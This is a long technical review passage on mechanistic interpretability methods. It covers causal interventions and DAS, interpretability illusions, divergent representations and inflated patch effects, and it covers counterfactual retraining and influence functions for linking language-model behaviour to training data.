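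They also suggest checking where ordinary activations lie within the subspace. For real subject-verb agreement, activations for singular subjects already lay in the region where patching produces singular verbs, and those for plural subjects lay in the plural region. For the false rule about gender, sentences about men and women formed two separate groups, but neither group lay in the region for the verb that the rule assigned to it. A map can therefore have a high IIA even though the states it identifies don't normally have the effects that the causal model assigns to them.

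### Judging a map by new cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a complicated map can establish implementation in a minimal sense. An experimenter can use such a map to control the network, and they see no reason to require more when the account covers only one fixed system and one fixed set of inputs. But they deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation. We usually want to know what a system will do with untested inputs, or after further training. If a child who compares shapes and faces follows the XNOR circuit, the same mechanism should work for arrows pointing up and down. If it doesn't, the child's internal state represents sameness only within a limited domain.

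Testing a map on names that were not in its training data can help tell a useful map from a lookup table. In one experiment, Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing, and the nonlinear map's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) fell to a low level. The map had therefore not captured a general way of tracking which name is repeated. Its perfect scores came from tests on new sentences that reused the training names. Testing on unseen pairs is thus a weak check if those pairs closely resemble the training data.

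How convincing generalisation is depends on how varied the new inputs are, since the gender rule also worked on unseen sentences. Choosing the inputs also means deciding what counts as the same task. A model that can tell whether a price lies between two numbers should presumably be able to do so in both Canadian dollars and Turkish lira, but some other changes of format are less clearly irrelevant.

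This choice matters even for the XNOR network. With inputs of 0 and 1, the network matches the circuit perfectly. If we give it (1, 0, 0.001, 0), both pairs differ, so the answer should be 1. But p is 1 and q is 0.001, so y is about 0.008, which we read as 0. The same mistake occurs whenever one pair's difference is more than 199 times the other's. We can say that the hidden units represent whether a pair matches when the inputs are zeros and ones, but over a wider range of numbers they represent how far apart the two numbers are. The later layers can then treat a difference much smaller than the other pair's as zero.

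## When does an intervention produce an effect the network itself does not?

Patching part of a state can change a network's output even when patching the whole state does not. For example, suppose a state has two coordinates, a and b. The network writes a feature to a, but the output equals b, which is 0 on every input. The base input produces the state (−1, 0) and the source input produces (1, 0), so the two states differ by (2, 0).

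We patch along a direction d by adding the part of this difference that lies along d. That part is (1, 1) when d = (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1) when d = (1, −1)/√2.

| What we patch | Patched state | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | +1 |
| Direction (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |

Whole-state patching recreates the state that the source input produces, where the output is 0, as it was for the base. The other two patches create states with b = 1 and b = −1, which no input produces. A researcher who tried only the first direction would see the output change and might wrongly conclude that the network uses the feature here.

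### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). In their terms, the coordinate *a* is disconnected because it varies with the feature but nothing later depends on it. The coordinate *b* is dormant because it could change the output but stays constant on ordinary inputs. Activations along a direction that mixes the two vary with the feature because of *a*, and changing them affects the output through *b*.

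They looked for such directions in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads, which signal the repeated name's position, and the name movers, which use that signal. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this MLP. A matrix turns its 3,072 neuron activations into the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream, so changing the activations along at least 2,304 independent directions has no effect on anything later in the network.

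Makelov and colleagues used DAS, which learns the direction to patch, to find one direction for name position in this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The table gives the percentage by which each patch lowered the model's preference for the right name, measured as a logit difference. A score above 100% means the patch reversed the preference on average, and a negative score means the patch strengthened it.

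| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later components use | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part of it that they ignore | 0% | 13.9% |

(For the residual stream, "later components" means only the three name movers, since no direction there is ignored by everything that follows.)

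As in the two-coordinate example, the ignored part in the MLP has no effect by itself, yet removing it from the learned direction eliminates most of the effect. In the residual stream, removing the ignored part from the learned direction barely changes its effect. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones. Random weights can't contain anything learned about names, so the search must have created the pathway.

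They expect such directions to be common. An MLP receives the residual stream, so its activations vary with many features it does not help process. Its output matrix can also write to almost any direction in the stream. Any MLP between two components that communicate through the stream could therefore contain such a direction.

The same problem affects attempts to find where a model stores a fact. Intervening on MLP directions found with DAS made GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect disappeared without the ignored part. Makelov and colleagues also studied ROME, which changes a fact through a small edit to an MLP's output weights. In layers 20 to 35, ROME's edits closely resembled interventions on a single direction, and those interventions also failed without the ignored part. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

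### Is the effect an illusion?

We can also describe the state in the two-coordinate example by its readings along the two diagonals instead of by a and b. Both readings then vary with the feature and affect the output, but their effects cancel. Nothing in the mathematics favours either description.

Makelov and colleagues accept that real MLPs could contain such cancelling mechanisms, but consider it unlikely because the cancellation would have to be almost exact and occur in many MLPs, even though most tasks seem to involve few components. Their argument also assumes that heads and MLPs are meaningful units. If we could freely mix activations from different components, it would be much harder to say which direction is the real one.

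Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label. The group, which includes developers of DAS, argues that activations naturally vary in directions that have no effect on later layers, so a correct direction may well have a component along them. They illustrate this with an example network from Makelov and colleagues. For an input x, its three neurons have activations (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second plus the third. The third neuron carries x, and when the input is 1, patching in this neuron's value for an input of 5 changes the output to 5. The neuron's direction is (0, 0, 1), and removing the component that has no effect on the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that vector gives only 1.8, so this test seems to reject a correct direction.

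However, patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter than that. Once we rescale it, the output is 5 again. The same happens with (1, 1, 0)/√2, which Makelov and colleagues call illusory in this network. The output depends on only one direction, so removing the part of either vector that doesn't affect the output leaves a vector along that direction. This small network therefore can't show whether the test separates correct directions from illusory ones.

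Wu and colleagues are more persuasive about the strength of the evidence. The MLP direction flipped the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. When they repeated the search, they got about the same figure in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They interpret the low figure as a failure to find any structure in the MLP. They also note that a large percentage change in the logit difference may mean little. If a patch lowers the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that such changes can still matter, because several components usually contribute to the answer. GPT-2 small normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1. A patch that removes almost half of that preference is significant, since three patches of that size would reverse the answer.

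The evidence on factual recall is weaker, because each direction was trained on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues note that such a direction may not work for any other pair, and that the only causal model it supports is one that returns the source's answer. If clear cases were found in real models, Wu and colleagues would regard them as evidence of latent causal structure.

Both sides can accept the measurements. A learned patch shows what the network would do if someone put it in that state. The −8% from whole-state patching is better evidence of what the MLP contributes on these inputs, and it does not support the idea that the MLP passes on the name's position.

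### States outside the natural range

Even a patch that uses only natural values can produce a state that the network never produces on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives a simple proof. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin, and two inputs produce the states (r, 0) and (0, r). Patching the second coordinate of (0, r) into (r, 0) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the coordinate axes avoid this problem.

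The paper also measured the divergence for three common methods in language models: adding a difference of means, replacing a state with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to rewrite activations in terms of a few active features), and a version of DAS. It used earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far one set of points has to move to match another. With all three methods, the altered states were further from natural states than natural states were from each other.

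Such divergence is harmless if later computation ignores it. It is pernicious if it activates a pathway that is silent on ordinary inputs. In one worked example, a network assigns an input to class A if the sum of three hidden units is positive. The third unit computes

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The natural states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. u₃ is 0 in all four. Subtracting the class B average from the class A average gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the first class B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which the network assigns to class A, as intended. But the other two units are now 0 and u₃ is 0.5, so the new answer comes entirely from a unit that natural inputs never activate.

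The change can also have effects that the test doesn't reveal. In an extended version of this network, the score for a third class, C, also depends on a number from the context. Without the edit, C can't win until this number exceeds 1.25, but with the edit, C wins as soon as it exceeds 0.75. An experimenter who tested only contexts where the number is below 0.75 would miss this effect.

Whether a divergence matters depends on the claim. The slides for *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* distinguish between finding *a* pathway that does something and finding *the* pathway that does it. An edit that activates an otherwise inactive unit may support the first claim but not the second. A divergence that leaves a layer's total output unchanged can still mislead someone studying the individual neurons whose contributions add up to that output.

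The proposed remedy is to penalise unnatural states during the search. For each patch, researchers average natural states that already have the variable values the patched state is supposed to have. If h* is this average and ĥ is the patched state, the search minimises

−log p(y*) + ε[½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h*)],

where the first term is the usual DAS loss and ε sets the strength of the penalty. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, small values of ε reduced the divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

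A second version drops the first term and applies the penalty only to the subspaces that represent variables. On artificial data with ten classes, it reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% with both methods. The subspaces it found also worked better on classes not used in the search. Across 30 searches, differences in divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on those classes.

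These results are promising, but the evidence for better generalisation comes only from small artificial tasks. The penalty also applies equally to harmless and pernicious divergence. As Liu and Chen found with planted pathways, an edit's distance from natural states poorly predicts whether it acts through a pathway the network does not normally use.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

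Learned patches often change the output more than whole-state patching does. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain why with the same kind of straight-line approximation as attribution patching. Let Δ be the source state minus the base state, and let w be the gradient of the output score with respect to the state. The effect of patching along d is then about

e(d) ≈ (w · d)(d · Δ).

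The effect of patching along d is the product of how strongly the output depends on d and how much the two inputs differ along it. If we split the state into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to w · Δ, the effect of patching the whole state. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if the remaining directions together push the output the opposite way.

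The largest possible effect of a single direction is

½(w · Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖),

and the direction that achieves it lies halfway between w and Δ. In the two-coordinate example, w is (0, 1) and Δ is (2, 0), so the maximum is 1 and the best direction is (1, 1)/√2. A search for the largest effect would thus pick exactly the direction that combines the disconnected and dormant coordinates.

The excess can also arise when the network does use the feature. If Δ is (1, 0) and w is (1, 1), patching the whole state changes the score by 1, and so does patching along the feature's own direction, (1, 0). Patching along the direction halfway between w and Δ changes the score by 1.207, even though that direction isolates the feature less cleanly than (1, 0) does. Patching at right angles to the halfway direction changes the score by −0.207.

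Over many pairs of inputs, e(d) averages to dᵀMd, where M is the average of ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ). The largest eigenvalue of M is the largest average effect that patching one direction can have, and the sum of all the eigenvalues is the average effect of patching the whole state. The network and the inputs fix the range of possible effects, but the training objective determines where in that range a learned direction falls. DAS normally minimises −log p(y*), which keeps falling as the patched network becomes more confident, so the objective rewards directions whose effect exceeds that of the real source input. A squared error with a particular effect as its target doesn't reward exceeding that effect.

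Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the last layer's vector at the last token, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect, T, as replacing the entire input. With its usual objective, the effect of DAS exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and its median ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times T across the models. When they started from the same directions but minimized the squared error from T instead, the effect was typically within about 3% of T. Because only the objective changed, this is strong evidence that most of the excess comes from the objective.

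The theory also predicts the largest possible effect before any training. If every pair has the same w direction, and θ is the angle between it and the average Δ, this maximum is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of the whole state. For tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7°, which gives a factor of about 3.3. In thirteen of the fourteen models, the median error of this prediction was between 2.1% and 5.6%. The exception, Gemma-2-9B, compresses its final logits, which makes the straight-line approximation less accurate. On a version of the indirect-object task with twenty names, however, even the best single direction had less effect than the whole state.

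DAS may exceed T only because it removes interference from a second feature in the whole state that opposes the first. In some of the grammatical tasks, for example, the source sentence changed the subject noun as well as its number. But when Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated these tasks with pairs that differed only in number, DAS still exceeded T in all 84 cases. Testing on new inputs doesn't remove the excess either, because a direction can exaggerate the effect in the same way for every input.

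Earlier in the network, they compared DAS with whole-state patching at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six small models. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 combinations, DAS moved the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, alone or combined with patching another region of the same layer. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T.

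Much of the excess came from attention. In one movie review, "cherished" is one of two words that reveal the reviewer's opinion. At this word in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, whole-state patching had an effect of 0.09 T and DAS 0.86 T. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their base-run values, the effect of DAS fell to 0.09 T. The learned patch had made later tokens attend more to the word, which the real source state did not do. Across all places, holding attention fixed removed 58% of the excess but only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching.

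### Rankings and a reporting check

CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, ranks methods by how far their patches move the output. DAS comes first, with a median score 2.1 to 3.1 times that of whole-state patching, depending on the model. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swaps the token positions of the base and source, which affects 19 of the tasks. After they corrected this, simple probes and differences of means scored close to whole-state patching, while DAS remained well above it.

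At the places DAS chose to intervene, its excess over whole-state patching accounted for its entire lead, so the lead did not come from finding better places. CausalGym also reports each score minus the score on a control task with arbitrary labels. By that measure, DAS beat whole-state patching on the median task at only the two smallest of nine model sizes. The ranking therefore mostly rewards an objective that seeks large effects. The benchmark's conclusions about mechanisms may still be right. For one construction, words such as "ever" that need a negative word before them, the path traced in CausalGym held up in the new comparison.

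Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports a learned effect:

1. Patch the whole state at the same place and measure the effect. Also measure what this place adds when patched together with one other region of the layer, in case the two act jointly, and use whichever effect is larger on the training pairs.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of this reference. If it is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the objective.
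3. If the reference is not clearly above zero but the learned effect is, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses this place.

In each case, they also repeat the learned patch with attention fixed. The check needs at most five patched runs per pair of inputs and no training. Its reference can still leave out a contribution that depends on three or more regions together, or on earlier tokens within a region.

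Whole-state patching detects inflated effects, but it can't detect every wrong direction. In the network with three neurons, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state. A reader should therefore look for several controls:

| Control | Error it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-state patching at the same place | The learned patch has more effect than the network produces there | A wrong direction whose effect is no larger than the whole state's |
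| Patching without the part that later layers ignore | The effect depends on a dormant pathway | Directions that become the same once the ignored part is gone |
| Repeating the search with random weights | The search creates a mechanism instead of finding one | Excess at a place the trained network does use |
| Testing on new names, facts and sentence patterns | The direction fits only its training pairs | An exaggeration shared by all inputs |
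| Checking for later units that are normally silent | The edit activates a hidden pathway | Unnatural combinations of normally active units |
| Keeping later attention weights fixed | The edit works by redirecting attention | Excess that doesn't involve attention |
| Trying the same edit in other contexts | The edit has side effects that the original test didn't trigger | Contexts that nobody tested |
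| Reporting both accuracy and logit difference | Perfect accuracy hides an excess, or a large logit change leaves answers the same | Whether the effect takes the normal route |

These controls can give conflicting results, as they do for the residual-stream direction for name position in GPT-2 small. Intervening on this direction also works on new names and sentence patterns, and most of the effect remains after removing the part that the name-mover heads don't read, so the direction probably tracks the signal those heads use. But the effect is about 14% larger than that of intervening on the whole residual stream, so the direction's score overstates how much that signal contributes.

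## What does retraining on altered data show?

In counterfactual retraining, researchers train a second model on altered data and compare it with the original, whereas every intervention described so far changes a network that is already trained.

### The basic experiment

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. Let X be a property of some training examples, such as a grammatical construction or a fact.

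1. Divide the training corpus into the examples that contain X and a base corpus that doesn't.
2. Train one model on everything and a second model, with the same initial weights, on the base corpus alone.
3. Test both on minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ only in X, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself".

A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. If only the model trained on all the data gets the pair right, its answer seems to have depended on the examples with X.

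Training a large model twice is expensive. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) avoid this by starting from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. They edit the documents that the model saw between this checkpoint and the next, repeat that stretch of training and compare the two resulting models. Because the model has already learned from earlier data, the comparison shows only what the edited stretch contributed.

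Deletion is the simplest way to alter the data, but researchers can also replace examples. To study gender bias, Nadkarni and colleagues swap "he" and "she" in documents that mention certain professions. Inserting sentences with invented words lets researchers control exactly how often a word appears in the training data. They can also change how often something occurs, as Wei and colleagues (2021) did in a study of verb agreement.

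The two models may differ for reasons that have nothing to do with X, so these experiments need several controls:

- Deleting examples leaves less text to learn from. Researchers can add other sentences to make up the difference, or train a third model on a corpus with random deletions. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, delete random sentences but keep every sentence that mentions a person, place or thing in the facts they study.
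- Two models trained on the same data also differ, because their initial weights and the order of their examples are random. Researchers can average over several random seeds, or give both models the same initial weights and order, as Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, do.
- An automatic filter may miss some examples of X, so researchers need to estimate how many remain and whether they could explain the result.

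### Learning a construction without seeing it

English allows phrases such as "a beautiful five days", even though "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, found only 2,448 such phrases in a corpus of 100 million words. They trained small transformers with and without the sentences containing these phrases, using three seeds for each condition and adding other text so that every model saw the same number of tokens.

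In each test, a model had to score the correct phrase above four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Models trained on the full corpus succeeded about 70% of the time, and models that had never seen the construction succeeded 47% of the time. Misra and Mahowald give the chance level as 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent. A model that ranked the five phrases at random would succeed 20% of the time, which is still far below 47%.

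The models must therefore have learned something relevant from other sentences. Researchers call examples of the construction itself "direct evidence" and other sentences that help a model learn it "indirect evidence".

Misra and Mahowald also replaced the real phrases with scrambled ones such as "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this corpus succeeded only 37% of the time on the scrambled order, but about 43% of the time on the real construction, which they had never seen. Ordinary English apparently helps models learn the real construction but not the scrambled one. To check whether examples missed by their filter could explain the results, they planted 300 scrambled phrases in a corpus, more than they thought the filter had missed, and the scores barely changed.

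They then deleted related constructions as well, to look for the indirect evidence. Phrases such as "a few days" and "five miles is a long way" treat a plural amount as a single unit. A model trained without these phrases gave unseen examples of the target construction a probability 36.5% lower on average. Adjectives normally follow "a" about 14.6 times as often as numerals do, and making numerals follow it equally often also had a large effect. Deleting phrases like "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference, although they look most like the target. Random deletions on the scale of the largest of these changes did less harm than the targeted deletions that had large effects.

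These related constructions mattered much less when the model also saw the target construction. Deleting one kind of evidence can have little effect because another kind is enough. Similarly, the contribution of the backup heads in GPT-2 small appears only after researchers remove the main heads.

Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) tested the same idea more broadly, using a Wikipedia corpus of 83 million words and 15 grammatical phenomena from BLiMP, a large benchmark of English minimal pairs. Deleting the direct evidence for a phenomenon generally had only modest effects. But for some phenomena, the researchers deleted a construction only where it contained words from the benchmark. The models could still see passives with other verbs, for example, so these cases test whether a model can extend a familiar construction to new words, not whether it can learn the construction without any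 examples.

### When indirect evidence is not enough

Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, found much weaker learning. They inserted sentences with invented words into 16 million words of Wikipedia and trained a small relative of BERT on the result. Suppose the test is whether "wug has devoted herself" is better than "wug has devoted himself". The model saw one of three kinds of sentence, between 0 and 100 times:

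- Direct evidence: "wug has devoted herself", the correct test sentence itself.
- The same structure with other words: "wug is painting herself".
- A different structure that still reveals the gender: "wug judges her work".

Direct evidence generally helped. Sentences with the same structure but different words helped in only about half of the seven phenomena tested, and sentences with a different structure rarely helped and in one case did harm. The more the model saw phrases such as "what no prey can wug", where the verb comes last because its object, "what", comes earlier, the worse it became at recognising that the verb needs an object. It seems to have learned that nothing follows the verb.

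Part of this weakness comes from the design. Oba and colleagues left the plural "-s" off their invented nouns so that the models could learn a noun's number only from the inserted sentences. When they restored the "-s", the models' accuracy at matching "this" or "these" to nouns they had never seen rose from 47.0% to 80.5%. The models could therefore generalize to new nouns when the nouns had the usual ending.

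Misra and Mahowald tested whether a model accepts a new combination of common words, such as "a beautiful five days", whereas Oba and colleagues tested whether it can work out the properties of "wug", a word it has met at most 100 times. Both results can be true if small models are better at recombining familiar words than at learning a new word's properties from indirect clues.

Sindlinger and colleagues' results may have a similar explanation. They trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, far more than the earlier filtering studies. Among other things, they tested words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative, as in "I'm not playing anymore". At 5.6 billion tokens, deleting sentences that used such words in their proper setting lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 54.0%, close to chance (50%). Few sentences containing these words can have remained, so the model may hardly have learned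 the words themselves. The test has only 100 minimal pairs and each model had only one seed, but the small number of pairs can't explain a 32-point drop.

### The poverty of the stimulus

In the poverty of the stimulus argument, some linguists claim that children hear too little evidence to learn certain rules of grammar and must therefore be born with knowledge of language. For example, English speakers turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question by moving "can", the auxiliary verb of the main clause, rather than "is", the first auxiliary verb in the sentence. Children rarely hear sentences that show which of these two rules is right, yet they learn the right one.

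Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, tested it on four phenomena, using corpora similar to the language children hear. They deleted all direct evidence from one version of each corpus and put it back at its natural rate in another, keeping the number of sentences equal. The table gives the transformers' percentage accuracy, averaged over three seeds. Chance is 50%.

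| Phenomenon | 10M words, without | 10M, with | 30M, without | 30M, with | 50M, without | 50M, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on moving question words | 68.2 | 67.9 | 72.0 | 78.9 | 72.2 | 76.2 |
| Yes/no questions | 55.7 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 53.3 | 53.8 | 54.1 |
| Reflexives such as "herself" | 52.8 | 53.4 | 57.6 | 57.3 | 65.1 | 62.1 |
| When "want to" can become "wanna" | 77.7 | 64.9 | 70.1 | 61.5 | 84.9 | 75.2 |

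Models trained without direct evidence all scored above chance, and restoring that evidence had no consistent effect. However, there was little to restore, since direct evidence made up only about 0.2% of sentences for yes/no questions and 0.07% for reflexives.

The scores for yes/no questions are also weak evidence that the transformers learned the right rule. Trained on 10 million words with no direct evidence, a simple statistical model that uses only the previous four tokens scored 60.7%, higher than the transformer. These tests must therefore partly measure local word patterns.

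The results for "wanna" show how a deletion can affect behaviour it wasn't meant to change. The corpora contained no direct evidence for this rule, yet accuracy was 9 to 13 points higher with the filtered versions. Yang and colleagues suggest that deleting ordinary questions made those with "wanna" relatively more common. Chance may also have contributed, since at 10 million words the scores for the unfiltered version had a standard deviation of 11.4 points across seeds.

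Retraining results also depend on the type of network. LSTMs trained on the filtered corpus of 50 million words scored only 45.8% on yes/no questions. A retraining result therefore shows what one type of network learns from the data, not just how much information the data contain.

### Removing facts

Nadkarni and colleagues found that neither removing the places where the two parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, occur together nor altering documents found with search methods fully explained what their model learned. Facts seem easier to isolate than grammar, because a researcher can search for sentences that mention both parts. Nadkarni and colleagues point out that altered data has a causal effect if it measurably changes the behaviour, even if other causes contribute, as their own results show they did.

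Oji and colleagues studied whether a model can use a fact it learned in English when it answers in Persian. They took an English model with 572 million parameters, which Glocker and colleagues had released in 2025, and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. The resulting model might complete a Persian sentence about where Einstein died because it learned the fact in English, because the Persian text also states it, or because it can guess from other clues. To separate these explanations, they altered the Persian text in three ways:

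- They deleted sentences that mention both parts of a fact, such as Einstein and Princeton.
- They deleted every sentence that mentions Einstein.
- They replaced those sentences with neutral ones that keep Einstein's name but not the fact.

The first change removed only 0.61% of the text and did not remove all the evidence for the facts. One likely reason is that a writer can name Einstein in one sentence and say where "he" died in the next. Deleting every mention of Einstein removes this evidence too, but the model may then fail only because it hasn't learned his name in Persian, which the neutral sentences test for.

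Oji and colleagues made guessing harder by choosing wrong answers that resembled the right one. For an Iranian poet's birthplace, the alternatives were other Iranian cities. With random cities from around the world, the model could often choose correctly just by associating a Persian name with Iran, which greatly inflated the apparent transfer. Under the strictest conditions, most facts the model had learned in English did not transfer to Persian.

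Sindlinger and colleagues ran a similar experiment within English, using 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They tested 3,221 facts whose two entities appeared together in at least ten sentences. The model trained on the full text got 20.5% of these facts right, and filtering lowered that by only 3.2 percentage points. The filtered model got 261 facts wrong that the full model had got right, but a drop of 3.2 points is only about 100 facts, which suggests that it also gained roughly 160. Sindlinger and colleagues explain that removing text about Warsaw, for instance, makes the model less likely to answer Warsaw when asked about other capitals, so it may now correctly choose Prague for the Czech Republic.

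Some of these gains and losses may also be due to chance. Each model had one seed and its own random ordering of the data. Without a second model trained on the full corpus, we can't tell how many of the 261 facts would have changed anyway.

### Estimating the effect of removing one example

Retraining a model without each of its millions of examples in turn is impossible. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model. Let L(θ, z) be the loss on example z, which measures the model's error when its weights are θ. Training on n examples gives the weights θ*. The increase in loss on a test item z′ after removing z and retraining is approximately

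(1/n) ∇L(θ*, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z).

The gradient ∇L(θ*, z) gives the rate at which the loss on z changes with each weight. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how sharply that loss rises as the weights move away from θ*. A positive result means that removing z would make the model worse on z′, so z supported the behaviour.

The formula comes from giving z a small extra weight ε in training. At the minimum of the training loss, the total gradient is zero. For it to stay zero as ε changes, the weights must move at the rate

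dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z).

Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n. Multiplying this by the rate at which the weights change with ε gives the change in the weights, and multiplying that by the gradient of the test loss gives the formula for the change in test loss.

Suppose a model has a single weight θ and is trained on the numbers 1, 2 and 6 with the loss ½(θ − z)². The best θ is their average, 3. For the example 6, the gradient is 3 − 6 = −3, and H is 1. The formula predicts that removing this example will change θ by (1/3)(−3) = −1, to 2. Retraining gives 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. The predicted change has the right sign but is too small, because removing one example removes a third of the data. In the same model with 1,000 examples, the prediction would differ from the true change by only 0.1%.

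This small model meets the formula's assumptions: training has reached a true minimum, the loss curves upwards in every direction around it, and the effect of removing an example is close to linear. Large networks usually don't meet them, because training typically stops before a minimum and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The standard remedies make H invertible but change what the formula estimates. Dai and colleagues therefore interpret a score as a measure of how strongly the trained model's preferences respond to giving a sentence more weight, not as a prediction of what retraining would do.

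Even an exact calculation of the effect of removing each example on its own would have limits. If two sentences teach the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both prevents the model from learning it. The effect of removing one example can also be smaller than the random differences between training runs.

Computing H exactly is also infeasible, because the Hessian of a model with 100 million weights has 10¹⁶ entries. Researchers use approximations, and Sindlinger and colleagues compared three. GradSim leaves out H and compares the gradients directly. TrackStar estimates H from how the gradients vary across examples. K-FAC approximates each layer's curvature using two much smaller matrices.

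### Do influence scores find the right examples?

Sindlinger and colleagues tested the influence scores on behaviours that had disappeared after filtering, so they knew which sentences the behaviours had depended on. For each minimal pair, they ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. They checked how many of the top ten had the relevant property.

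For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the construction. The best figure was 51% both for words like "anymore" and for rules about question words, and 30% for reflexives. For facts, the best figure was 35% with the general corpus and 26% with Wikipedia. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical phenomena, and TrackStar did best on facts.

A keyword search did even better on reflexives, finding relevant sentences 100% of the time, probably because the two test sentences differ in a word such as "himself", which the search could look for directly. The search was about as good as the best influence method on the rules about question words and worse elsewhere. So influence scores don't always find relevant sentences much better than a keyword search does.

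K-FAC often chose sentences that don't state the fact in question. With the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences it ranked in the top ten mentioned only one of the fact's two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues had scaled every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short sentence.

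But a sentence without the property isn't necessarily a mistake. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could support "The boy hurt himself" because it also links a boy to a masculine pronoun. Such indirect evidence might explain the earlier filtering results. The only way to find out is to remove such sentences and retrain the model.

Dai and colleagues retrained models on altered data for the 15 phenomena that Patil and colleagues had studied. They first trained five models on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and, for each phenomenon, scored every sentence by its influence on the model's preference for correct sentences. They then set aside the direct evidence, selected the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences (about 2.5% of the corpus), and retrained without them. They also trained a control model without 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency.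 Finally, they tested the models on minimal pairs they had not used to choose the sentences.

Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than removing the random ones for every phenomenon in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the influential sentences also reduced accuracy more than removing 60,000 sentences chosen by a keyword search. For the five phenomena with enough direct evidence, Dai and colleagues instead removed 60,000 sentences that provided it, and even this reduced accuracy less.

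These results are strong evidence that the scores identify sentences that affect the model's accuracy. Dai and colleagues removed many sentences at once, so the test doesn't depend on whether the formula correctly predicts the effect of removing any single one. Removing the evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points and on others by a median of 0.3, which suggests that the sentences don't simply help with language in general. The selected sentences also met some of the structural conditions of the phenomenon 4.7 times as often as random ones.

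The largest losses are harder to interpret, because they generally came from phenomena that the original models had not learned well. On one such phenomenon, the original models were right only 55% of the time. A model that had lost the rule would score about 50%, so a score below that means it now chooses the wrong sentence more often than the right one. This could happen because Dai and colleagues removed the sentences that most favoured the right answer from the training data and left those that favoured the wrong one.

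Direct evidence also stayed in the corpus throughout, so the experiment shows that indirect evidence contributes to what models learn, but not that it is enough by itself. Patil and colleagues and Misra and Mahowald tested whether it is enough.

### From training data to internal states

Because retraining can change every activation in a network, it doesn't show which internal state is responsible for a difference in behaviour. The same neuron may also do different things in the original and retrained models, so comparing them one neuron at a time won't necessarily reveal what the original learned from the deleted examples.

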